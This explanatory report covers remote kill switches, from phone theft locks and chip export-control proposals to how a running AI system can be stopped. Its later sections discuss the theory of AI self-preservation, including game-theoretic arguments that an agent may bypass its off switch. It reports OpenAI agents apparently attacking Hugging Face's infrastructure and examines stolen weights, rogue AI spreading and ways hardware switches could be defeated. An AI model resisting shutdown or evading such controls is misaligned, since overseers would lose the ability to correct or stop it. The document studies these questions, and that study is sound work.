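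California passed a law in 2014, SB 962, that requires such locks. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014), it covers smartphones made from July 1, 2015, and allows the owner to turn the lock off. Fortune (2014) reports that Minnesota had already passed a law requiring locks, but did not require them to be on by default. Supporters of the California law considered that requirement essential because they believed thieves would give up only if they expected every stolen phone to be worthless. California retailers face a fine of $500 to $2,500 for selling phones without the technology.

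CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* (2015) reports figures for three cities that officials released in February 2015. PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California* gives a national estimate.

| Place | All robberies and thefts | Smartphone thefts | iPhone thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2013 to 2014 | Down 22% | Down 27% | Down 40% |
| New York, same comparison | Not given | Down 16% | Down 25% |
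| London, over a year | Not given | Down 40% | Not given |
| United States, 2013 to 2014 | Not given | Down 32%, from 3.1 million to 2.1 million | Not given |

California's requirement could not have caused any of these falls because it did not yet apply. At most, they reflect the locks that makers had already introduced. San Francisco's district attorney later credited the law with a 50% fall since 2013, according to MacSurfer's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*, but that period began well before the law took effect.

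It is also difficult to isolate the effect of the locks, because crime in general was falling in San Francisco. If iPhone thefts had merely followed the 22% fall in all robberies and thefts, 78 would have remained for every 100 the year before. Instead, 60 remained, which is 23% fewer than 78. That 23% is a fairer indication of what the lock may have achieved than the full 40%, but it still assumes that nothing else affected iPhone thefts in particular.

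Some thieves may have switched to other phones. In New York, thefts of Samsung phones rose in early 2014 while thefts of iPhones fell. The starting year also matters, because thefts often fall after an unusually bad year whatever anyone does. Fortune reported that San Francisco's 2,400 phone thefts in 2013 were 23% more than the year before.

Comparing California with other states doesn't solve the problem, because thieves in states such as Nevada soon faced the same locks. Makers said that most phones sold anywhere in the United States would meet the California standard, according to CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015). The larger fall for iPhones makes it likely that the lock deterred some theft, but these figures can't show how much.

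### Arguments for remote shutdown

Preventing theft is the best-supported reason for locking phones remotely. A lock can even protect an owner who has turned it off, because a thief can't tell which phones have one. The main objection is that thieves can still sell a locked phone's screen and cameras. Apple has partly addressed this by extending its lock to individual components. Locks also affect phones that weren't stolen. Recycling firms receive working phones whose owners forgot to remove the lock, and they often have to break them up for materials.

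Remote shutdown can also disable products whose owners ignore a safety recall. In 2016 Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 because the battery could catch fire. By December customers had returned about 93% of those sold in the United States, and Samsung announced an update that would stop the rest from charging. The mobile operator Verizon at first refused to distribute the update because some customers would have no other phone for emergencies while travelling over the holidays. Verizon released it in January. The delay gave those customers time to find a replacement but left them carrying a fire hazard.

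The owner of a lost phone or laptop may care more about the data than the device. If the device is online, a remote command can erase the data before a stranger gets in. But anyone who takes over the owner's account can send the same command. In August 2012, attackers persuaded Apple's support staff to let them into the journalist Mat Honan's account, then erased his phone, tablet and laptop. He had no recent backup of the laptop, which held photographs of his daughter. Regular backups would have limited the damage while leaving remote erasure available in case of loss.

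### Arguments against it

Many buyers object that they don't really own a product that somebody else can switch off. In his lawsuit, Gawronski compared the Kindle deletions to Amazon entering customers' homes to take back paper books. Sellers can reply that the terms of sale describe a licence, and that a buyer who gets a full refund has lost little. That reply is more convincing for a 99-cent book than for notes or a house full of devices that depend on one hub. Sellers could answer much of the objection by stating before the sale how long the servers will run, and by letting the product work locally after that.

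The holder of the switch may also abuse it, for example to pressure a borrower who disputes a debt. Legislators can restrict the switch without banning it. California requires some car dealers to warn buyers before disabling a car and to let them start it for another 24 hours in an emergency. Opponents of the state's phone law feared that police might use it to silence phones. They included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group whose objections appear in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for a smartphone ‘kill switch’*. The law addresses this by applying an existing rule, under which officials normally need a court order to interrupt communications. Such rules help only if people can tell that somebody has used the switch, and the Polish workshop needed specialists to establish that its trains had been locked.

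The third objection is that a switch able to stop every product a company has sold attracts attackers, because they need to break into only one system. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's account to disable more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. Customers missed work, and some had their cars towed to mechanics, who found nothing wrong. The trouble stopped when the dealer changed its passwords.

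Attackers can use an ordinary remote management system to disable devices that have no built-in kill switch. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, attackers entered the network that the American company Viasat used to manage its satellite modems. They sent management commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory, disabling tens of thousands of them across Europe. A German wind turbine company lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines, although the turbines kept generating electricity.

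Designers can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a command, having each device check a digital signature, and limiting how many devices anyone can stop at once. Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 tractors and its system accepts no more than 50 locking commands a day. An intruder who goes unnoticed for a day can stop at most 50 tractors. The maker can still lock stolen tractors, since few are stolen on any one day. But stopping the whole fleet for a safety recall would take more than five years, so the maker would need a way to bypass the limit, and an attacker would look for it.

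### Nvidia and the chip proposals

Nvidia, which designs most of the processors used for AI, made the attack-target objection in a dispute over chip smuggling. US export controls restrict which of its chips may go to China, but smugglers have got around them. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, described two remedies to Reuters (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). Regulators would require a way to check where exported chips were, and chips without a valid export licence would not start.

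The location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner. The method shows roughly which country the chip is in and doesn't affect whether the chip works.

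U.S. Senator Tom Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed days later and would have required location checks on exported chips within 180 days. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study further measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy took this to include slowing a chip down or fitting it with a kill switch, and warned of new vulnerabilities.

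A Chinese regulator also summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips. Nvidia responded in early August 2025, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its security chief argued that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The statement cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government design that encrypted communications but let officials obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and officials' ability to obtain the keys undermined users' trust.

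Nvidia also rejects the comparison with phones, because a phone's owner controls the tracking and erasing features and can decline them. A switch in a chip would be permanent and beyond the user's control. The company likens it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

A switch that serves the owner does differ from one used against the owner, and the Viasat attack supports the worry about a single point of failure. The car comparison is weaker than Nvidia intended, since millions of borrowers have driven cars with starter interrupts. Those devices have caused real harm, but lenders and regulators treat them as something to control by rules. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the argument against kill switches doesn't apply to location checks, because timing a reply requires neither a kill switch nor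 a backdoor. Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose both kill switches and location checks. According to Reuters, China accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of its sales in the fiscal year before the proposals.

Congress then moved away from disabling chips. A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In June a member offered similar provisions for the annual defence bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), these provisions don't direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would limit where a chip works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The amendment's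 wording is narrower, since it doesn't oblige the department to require kill switches but also doesn't prohibit a chipmaker from adding one.

An industry association to which Nvidia belongs had called the bill's tracking requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

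On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that mainly rent out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds", to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips when US export control officials carry out inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse it. When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, it was optional and could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. The new requirement makes tracking mandatory for these customers but doesn't give Nvidia a way to turn off their chips.

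In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Officials would know if a chip turned up in the wrong country but could not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online. This check-in requirement would let a regulator decide which chips could run.

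## Where a running AI system can be stopped

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can shut them down. People often respond to warnings about dangerous AI by saying that a model is a program on a computer, and computers can be switched off. The same article quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them".

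The reply depends on five premises:

1. Somebody notices the danger in time.
2. They can find the parts that are running.
3. They, or somebody they can call on, can reach those parts.
4. Stopping the system costs less than letting it continue.
5. The system does not prevent the stop.

All five premises may hold for a shop's chatbot, but several fail for a program that has spread to thousands of computers. Whether a system would prevent its own shutdown depends on its behavior, while the other premises depend mostly on where the system runs and how well people have prepared.

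### Seven places to intervene

A company that hosts an AI model runs copies of it on inference servers, often in several data centres. The harness that calls the model often runs on the customer's machine.

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The harness runs on a server in the wholesaler's office. At 2 p.m. the agent reads a forged invoice and instructs the bank to pay £48,000 at 6 p.m. The bank accepts the instruction and puts it in its own queue. The bookkeeper notices the fraud at 3 p.m., while a second forged invoice is still in the agent's inbox.

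| Where | Who can stop it there | What stops | What continues, besides the queued payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference servers at every site | The AI company | The model's output for all customers | The harness, which may keep retrying or switch to another company's model |
| The wholesaler's access to the model | The AI company or the wholesaler | The model's output for the wholesaler | The harness, and the service for other customers |
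| Harness | The wholesaler | The agent's requests to the model and the bank | Any separate task that the agent scheduled |
| Credential for the bank | The wholesaler or the bank | New payments by the agent | The agent's other work, such as email |
| The office's network connection | The wholesaler | The harness's contact with the model and the bank | The harness, which can resume once someone reconnects it |
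| Power at one data centre | The AI company or the building's owner | The copies of the model there, and everyone else's programs | Copies at other sites, which take over the requests |
| Chips (proposed) | Whoever licenses the chips | All work on those chips, once their permission runs out | Copies on chips without the switch |

None of these stops cancels the £48,000 payment. The bookkeeper has to cancel it with the bank before 6 p.m., and she should do that first. She can then revoke the agent's credential and shut down the harness so that the agent doesn't pay the second invoice. If the agent has been using her login, revoking it may lock her out before she can cancel the payment, so the agent should have its own.

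The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, published advice on AI agents on August 20, 2026. It recommends that organisations maintain the ability to rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. It also recommends logging what agents do and making each action traceable to a particular system or user. In the wholesaler's case, the bookkeeper would know from such a log which payments to cancel.

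Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Under earlier NCSC guidance, as CyberMaterial summarises it, an organisation should decide before deployment who may shut an agent down, and should use temporary credentials that it can revoke when a task is complete. A credential that expires after an hour limits the damage even if nobody notices a problem.

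### Noticing the danger and tracing it

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows how long it can take to trace an AI system. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage of it give the dates of the attack and its discovery.

- **July 11 to 13:** The agents attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion, disclosed it without knowing the source.
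- **July 20:** OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced the connection publicly.

Tracing the intrusion therefore took four days from the disclosure and a week from the end of the attack.

Governments might have the same difficulty tracing an attack. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to find out who or what was behind the attack before they could settle on an international response.

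Axios reports that OpenAI's responders must now pause the suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff therefore don't have to prove that something is wrong before they act, which should shorten the delay but also cause some needless pauses. Half an hour is still a long time for a fast system. At the average rate of Knight Capital's losses in 2012, a half-hour delay would cost about $300 million.

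OpenAI's current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, according to Axios. That is encouraging, but engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for, and the next incident may be different.

Even with a reliable monitor, people must decide which signs justify stopping an AI system. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on the best warning signs that humans are losing control of a system, and no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Responders who wait for more evidence may have to find the system on more machines.

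### A hosted model and a downloaded one

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models at the US government's order, which tested how quickly a company can stop a hosted service.

- **June 9:** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.
- **June 12, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time:** Anthropic received the order to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. An Axios article that Perez cites gives the company 90 minutes to take Fable down.
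- **The same day:** Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
- **June 26:** The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos.
- **June 30 and July 1:** Anthropic restored access and then redeployed Fable worldwide. It had trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method of bypassing the safeguards that had prompted the order.

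Anthropic could find and reach the running copies because it controlled access to them. A narrower stop would have required a way to sort users by nationality, which the company lacked. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that AI developers and their customers now need to consider controls on users' nationality.

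The case is weaker evidence about whether people can recognise a danger in time. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

The order would have achieved much less if Anthropic had published the weights. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that nobody can recall or patch a model once its weights are public, and that people can remove or forge the data showing where a copy came from.

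A company that hosts a model can lose the ability to stop it if someone steals the weights. If the weights are 70 billion numbers, each stored in two bytes, they fill a 140-gigabyte file, which an intruder could copy in about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. The company could then switch off every server it owns without stopping the intruder's copy. Protecting the weights therefore helps to preserve the ability to stop the model later.

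There are still some ways to stop a downloaded model. If somebody runs it on rented chips, the cloud provider can close their account. Ansari rates this method as ready today, but the customer can move to a provider in another country, and it doesn't work on machines that people own. A bank can also revoke the credential of an agent that runs on a downloaded model, as it can for the wholesaler's agent.

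Large models need expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which might help investigators find them. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic. These tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Investigators can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation by power consumption alone. Most of this research concerns training, but someone trying to stop a downloaded model needs to detect inference.

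### When copies have spread worldwide

If a dangerous AI system had spread worldwide, responders might consider shutting down the network that connects its copies. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines this and two other measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

One way to shut down the internet is to disable the domain name system, the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Many other computers keep copies of the root servers' records, so most lookups would fail only about a day after the root servers were shut down. An AI system could also bypass the directory by using numerical addresses.

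A second way is to disrupt routing. Large networks continually announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest networks withdrew their announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those networks are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change.

Responders could also disconnect the physical links. More than 1,000 exchange points join networks, and companies operate or plan more than 600 undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still work.

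All three ways would interrupt finance, public safety and other services. They might stop an AI system from spreading or coordinating its copies, but they wouldn't shut down the copies already running. People would still have to remove those, without the internet to coordinate the work.

The second measure is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. A single detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack.

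The last measure is to release a specialised program that hunts down the rogue AI or competes with it for computing power. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people might lose control of the program. The Morris worm showed that someone who releases a self-copying program may be unable to stop it.

Vermeer concludes that these measures are unlikely to be reliable or effective in an extreme case where the AI has already spread or is likely to. He names cutting power to data centres and separating networks as local options but does not assess them. He suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres could be preferable to a nuclear detonation if responders know which machines are involved.

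Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have paid much more attention to preventing a loss of control than to responding to one. His proposed framework combines containment with resilience, meaning preparations that let infrastructure and institutions withstand such an incident.

### Off switches inside chips

Every copy of a model needs chips to run on, so a switch in the chips could stop copies that nobody has found. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as directing data one way or another, and would allow it only with recent permission. The permission works as follows:

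1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
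5. Each permitted operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the operation it controls, and the chip stops working properly.

To stop the chip, the authoriser stops issuing licences. Petrie chose this dead man's switch because an "off" signal might not reach a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. Since each licence is valid for only one nonce, the chip's owner can't reuse it. The block contains only the public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so taking the chip apart doesn't reveal the secret key.

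Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the essential circuits beside them.

The size of the allowance determines how quickly the switch works. Suppose a licence lasts three days at full speed, and a chip renews it an hour before someone raises the alarm. The chip can run for another 71 hours at full speed, or 142 hours at half speed, because the allowance counts operations, not time. Petrie suggests licences that last several days, to allow time to repair a network failure.

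Cutting the power would stop the chips immediately and reset their allowances to zero, so they would need new licences before they could work again. This would also slow a data centre's recovery from an ordinary power failure.

According to Ansari, hardware off switches are plausible but have no working prototypes. He cites estimates that such hardware would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. Until it is widespread, a dangerous model could run on older chips.

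*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier version that might take only a year. The chip's firmware checks the licence, so some existing chips could use it. Someone with physical access to the chip could defeat the firmware version more easily, although repeating the attack reliably on thousands of chips might be difficult.

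In the embedded design, anyone who steals the secret key can issue unlimited licences, and losing every copy would permanently disable the chips. Keeping more backups makes loss less likely but gives thieves more places to look. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve a licence. Requiring approval from a majority of the parties, rather than all of them, would prevent any one party from shutting the chips down by refusing.

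A design flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate work. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. He thinks altering thousands of chips one at a time would be uneconomic even for a government, but a government could insert a backdoor at the factory that affects a whole production run.

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it would let a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, disable computers in other countries. Sharing the decision among several governments might weaken this objection, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

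Shutting down a whole chip can also be excessive. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that it disrupts other work on the same system, and that some threats don't require a complete halt. It proposes chips that can slow AI down when needed. Petrie suggests that future licences might cover only approved models or tasks, which would let a regulator stop one model without disabling the chip for everything else.

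### The cost of stopping a service that others need

People who can stop an AI system may hesitate because others depend on it. Suppose 2,000 businesses use an AI service and each loses £500 for every hour it is down, so a one-hour stop costs £1 million. An alarm goes off, and if it is correct, the service will cause £50 million of damage in that hour unless it is stopped. On cost alone, the operator should stop the service if the probability that the alarm is correct is above 2%, because 2% of £50 million is £1 million.

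If the businesses have a fallback that reduces their losses to £100 an hour each, the stop costs £200,000 and the threshold falls to 0.4%. Preparing for an outage therefore makes it reasonable to stop the service on weaker evidence. The calculation is less useful when nobody can estimate the damage, or when a stop could endanger people, for example in a hospital.

A fallback might be an older model, another company's service or a manual procedure. In June, Anthropic's customers could still use its other models. But an older model from the same company may share the fault that prompted the stop, and another company's servers may not have the capacity for thousands of new customers in one afternoon. A manual procedure avoids both problems but requires staff who know how to carry it out.

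Stopping AI services can also disable defences against an attack. Cyber-defenders had access to Mythos 5 until June 12, when they lost it along with everyone else. According to an OpenAI statement that Perez quotes, Hugging Face's "security team and agents" detected and stopped the July intrusion. The defenders apparently relied on AI agents too, so a general shutdown of AI services might have hindered them.

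*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how dependence on AI could become harder to reverse as institutions hand over more of their work. People can delegate work without losing control if they keep the power to decide and a practical way to replace the system. For instance, a tax office could switch off its AI for a day each year to find out whether its staff can still process returns.

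## Whether an AI system would have reason to prevent its shutdown

People who answer warnings about AI by pointing to the off switch assume that the system will not stop them from using it. In a 1951 radio lecture on whether computers can think, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines in a subservient position, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a reason why that might fail when he warned in *Science* that a machine can act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before it finishes. He concluded that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

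Wiener worried that a machine might act too quickly for people to stop it. Later theorists asked whether a machine that pursues a goal would also have a reason to interfere with its off switch. They call such a machine an agent and say it has preferences, meaning only that it would choose one option over another.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation helps an agent achieve most goals, so it would try to preserve itself even if nobody had programmed it to. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in his *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve many different final goals in many different situations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the argument for self-preservation as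 "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot would have reason to avoid shutdown even without a fear of death if it correctly predicted that it couldn't deliver coffee once switched off.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment with game-playing programs that earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. The programs avoided dying even when death only returned them to the start of the game, because the start had become too familiar.

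The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. For many goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad's first objection is that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 if an agent has several goals. A robot might value fetching the coffee at 5 and respecting its owner's wishes at 20. Resisting shutdown would help it fetch the coffee but go against its owner's wishes, so the robot would lose more than it gained. The inference requires an assumption about which goals the agent has and how much weight it gives each.

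He also finds step 3 too weak to support claims about human extinction. Those claims hold only if agents would avoid shutdown even when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would frustrate many goals, including most that involve people, so one would have to assume that the agent doesn't value human welfare or values its other goals more. The objection doesn't rule out smaller dangers. An agent that resists shutdown to finish deleting the wrong files fits the three steps without any such assumption, provided its other goals don't prevent this.

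Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one of their examples, in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. The rooms offer further choices, while shutdown offers none. Having more alternatives can make shutdown less likely to be the best option, as a simpler case shows. An agent can either shut down or settle permanently in any of nine other states. If each state's value is random, shutdown is best for only one goal in ten. With 999 other states, it is best for one goal in a thousand.

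The calculation averages over all possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to take training into account. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of values that produces the best behaviour in the situations it met during training. In a new situation, some of those sets would lead the agent to choose shutdown. But for each of these, there is another set that differs only in swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state to which the agent can keep returning. An agent with the swapped values would choose to stay on if it gave enough weight to later rewards. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of value sets that lead to shutdown.

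Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these values are equally likely. Under that assumption, a model trained not to steal goats or garden snakes would have at most an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone. Models generalize to new cases much better than that, though not perfectly. Experiments are needed to show whether they do so for shutdown commands.

According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a tendency to avoid shutdown would be a reason to expect disaster only if agents believed they had to disempower humanity to prevent their shutdown.

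### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent would not interfere with its off switch. In their model, a robot's goal is to benefit a human, but it is uncertain what she wants. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or press the switch.

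Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4.
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8.

Deferring is better because the human presses the switch exactly when the action would have lost 20, so her decision gives the robot information it lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. If the switch is triggered by something unrelated to the action's value, such as a lightning strike, deferring gives the robot no useful information and is never better on average than choosing the better of acting and switching off.

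Real people make mistakes. If the human errs with probability *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This exceeds 4, the value of bypassing the switch, only if *e* is below one third. If the robot expects a higher error rate than that, it estimates that bypassing the switch is better than deferring.

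An AI system should sometimes prevent its shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. For less extreme cases, they assume that people err less often when more is at stake. If the human wrongly blocks the action worth +10 12% of the time but allows the one worth −20 only 2% of the time, deferring to the human is worth about 7.

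The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's judgement. The next table has the same two outcomes and varies only the probability that the robot assigns to the good one.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
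| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is good expects no benefit from letting a person decide whether to shut it down, even if that person's judgment is perfect, and it expects a worse outcome if the person might make a mistake. This holds even if the robot is wrong about the action, because it calculates from its own beliefs.

Many machine learning systems produce a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned what a human wanted from 30 of her choices, some of them mistaken. The robot that kept only a best estimate never deferred to her, while three that tracked their uncertainty in different ways sometimes did. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling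 game* (2025) proves that when the human makes mistakes, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, though not always sufficient.

A robot that knows almost nothing about the human's wishes can't pick out a useful action to propose, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. Deference may therefore reduce usefulness more in complex work.

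Their game also has only one round, and the human is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide whether to stop. The game assumes that the robot can disable the switch. Whether an AI agent can do so depends on which requests its harness will carry out.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. The value of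 running the code depends on both the version the computer runs and the version the code works on.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she blocks it. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she allows it. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

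A better plan is for the assistant to run the older code without asking and wait for the user's decision when it has the newer code, which she then allows only on version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses the switch half the time, although it wants exactly what the user wants and she reasons perfectly. Someone who saw it act without asking couldn't tell from that alone whether it was following a good plan or pursuing the wrong goal.

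If the user knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss. However, Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can defer less as the user learns more. Withholding information from the assistant can also reduce deference. If either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the better-informed side can make every decision, but a channel that carries only part of the information may reduce deference.

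The philosopher Sven Neth questioned the robot's reasoning in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), arguing that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not expect to learn what people want. The theorem about free information assumes that an agent maximises expected value and updates its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. A more risk-averse agent may turn down free information. Benavoli and colleagues accept that it is still an open problem how AI agents should update their beliefs over time.

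Whether a robot has reason to prevent its shutdown also depends on the assumptions made about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to other beliefs and kinds of irrationality. Benavoli and colleagues object that it represents an irrational human as someone who picks the worst option, which few people do. They are more concerned about people who have to choose between options they can't compare. Such a person may choose one option today and the other tomorrow, and a robot would mistake the inconsistency for error. Developers often train language models on this kind of forced choice between two answers.

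### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error could come to avoid interruptions without planning to. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't distort what it learns about its task.

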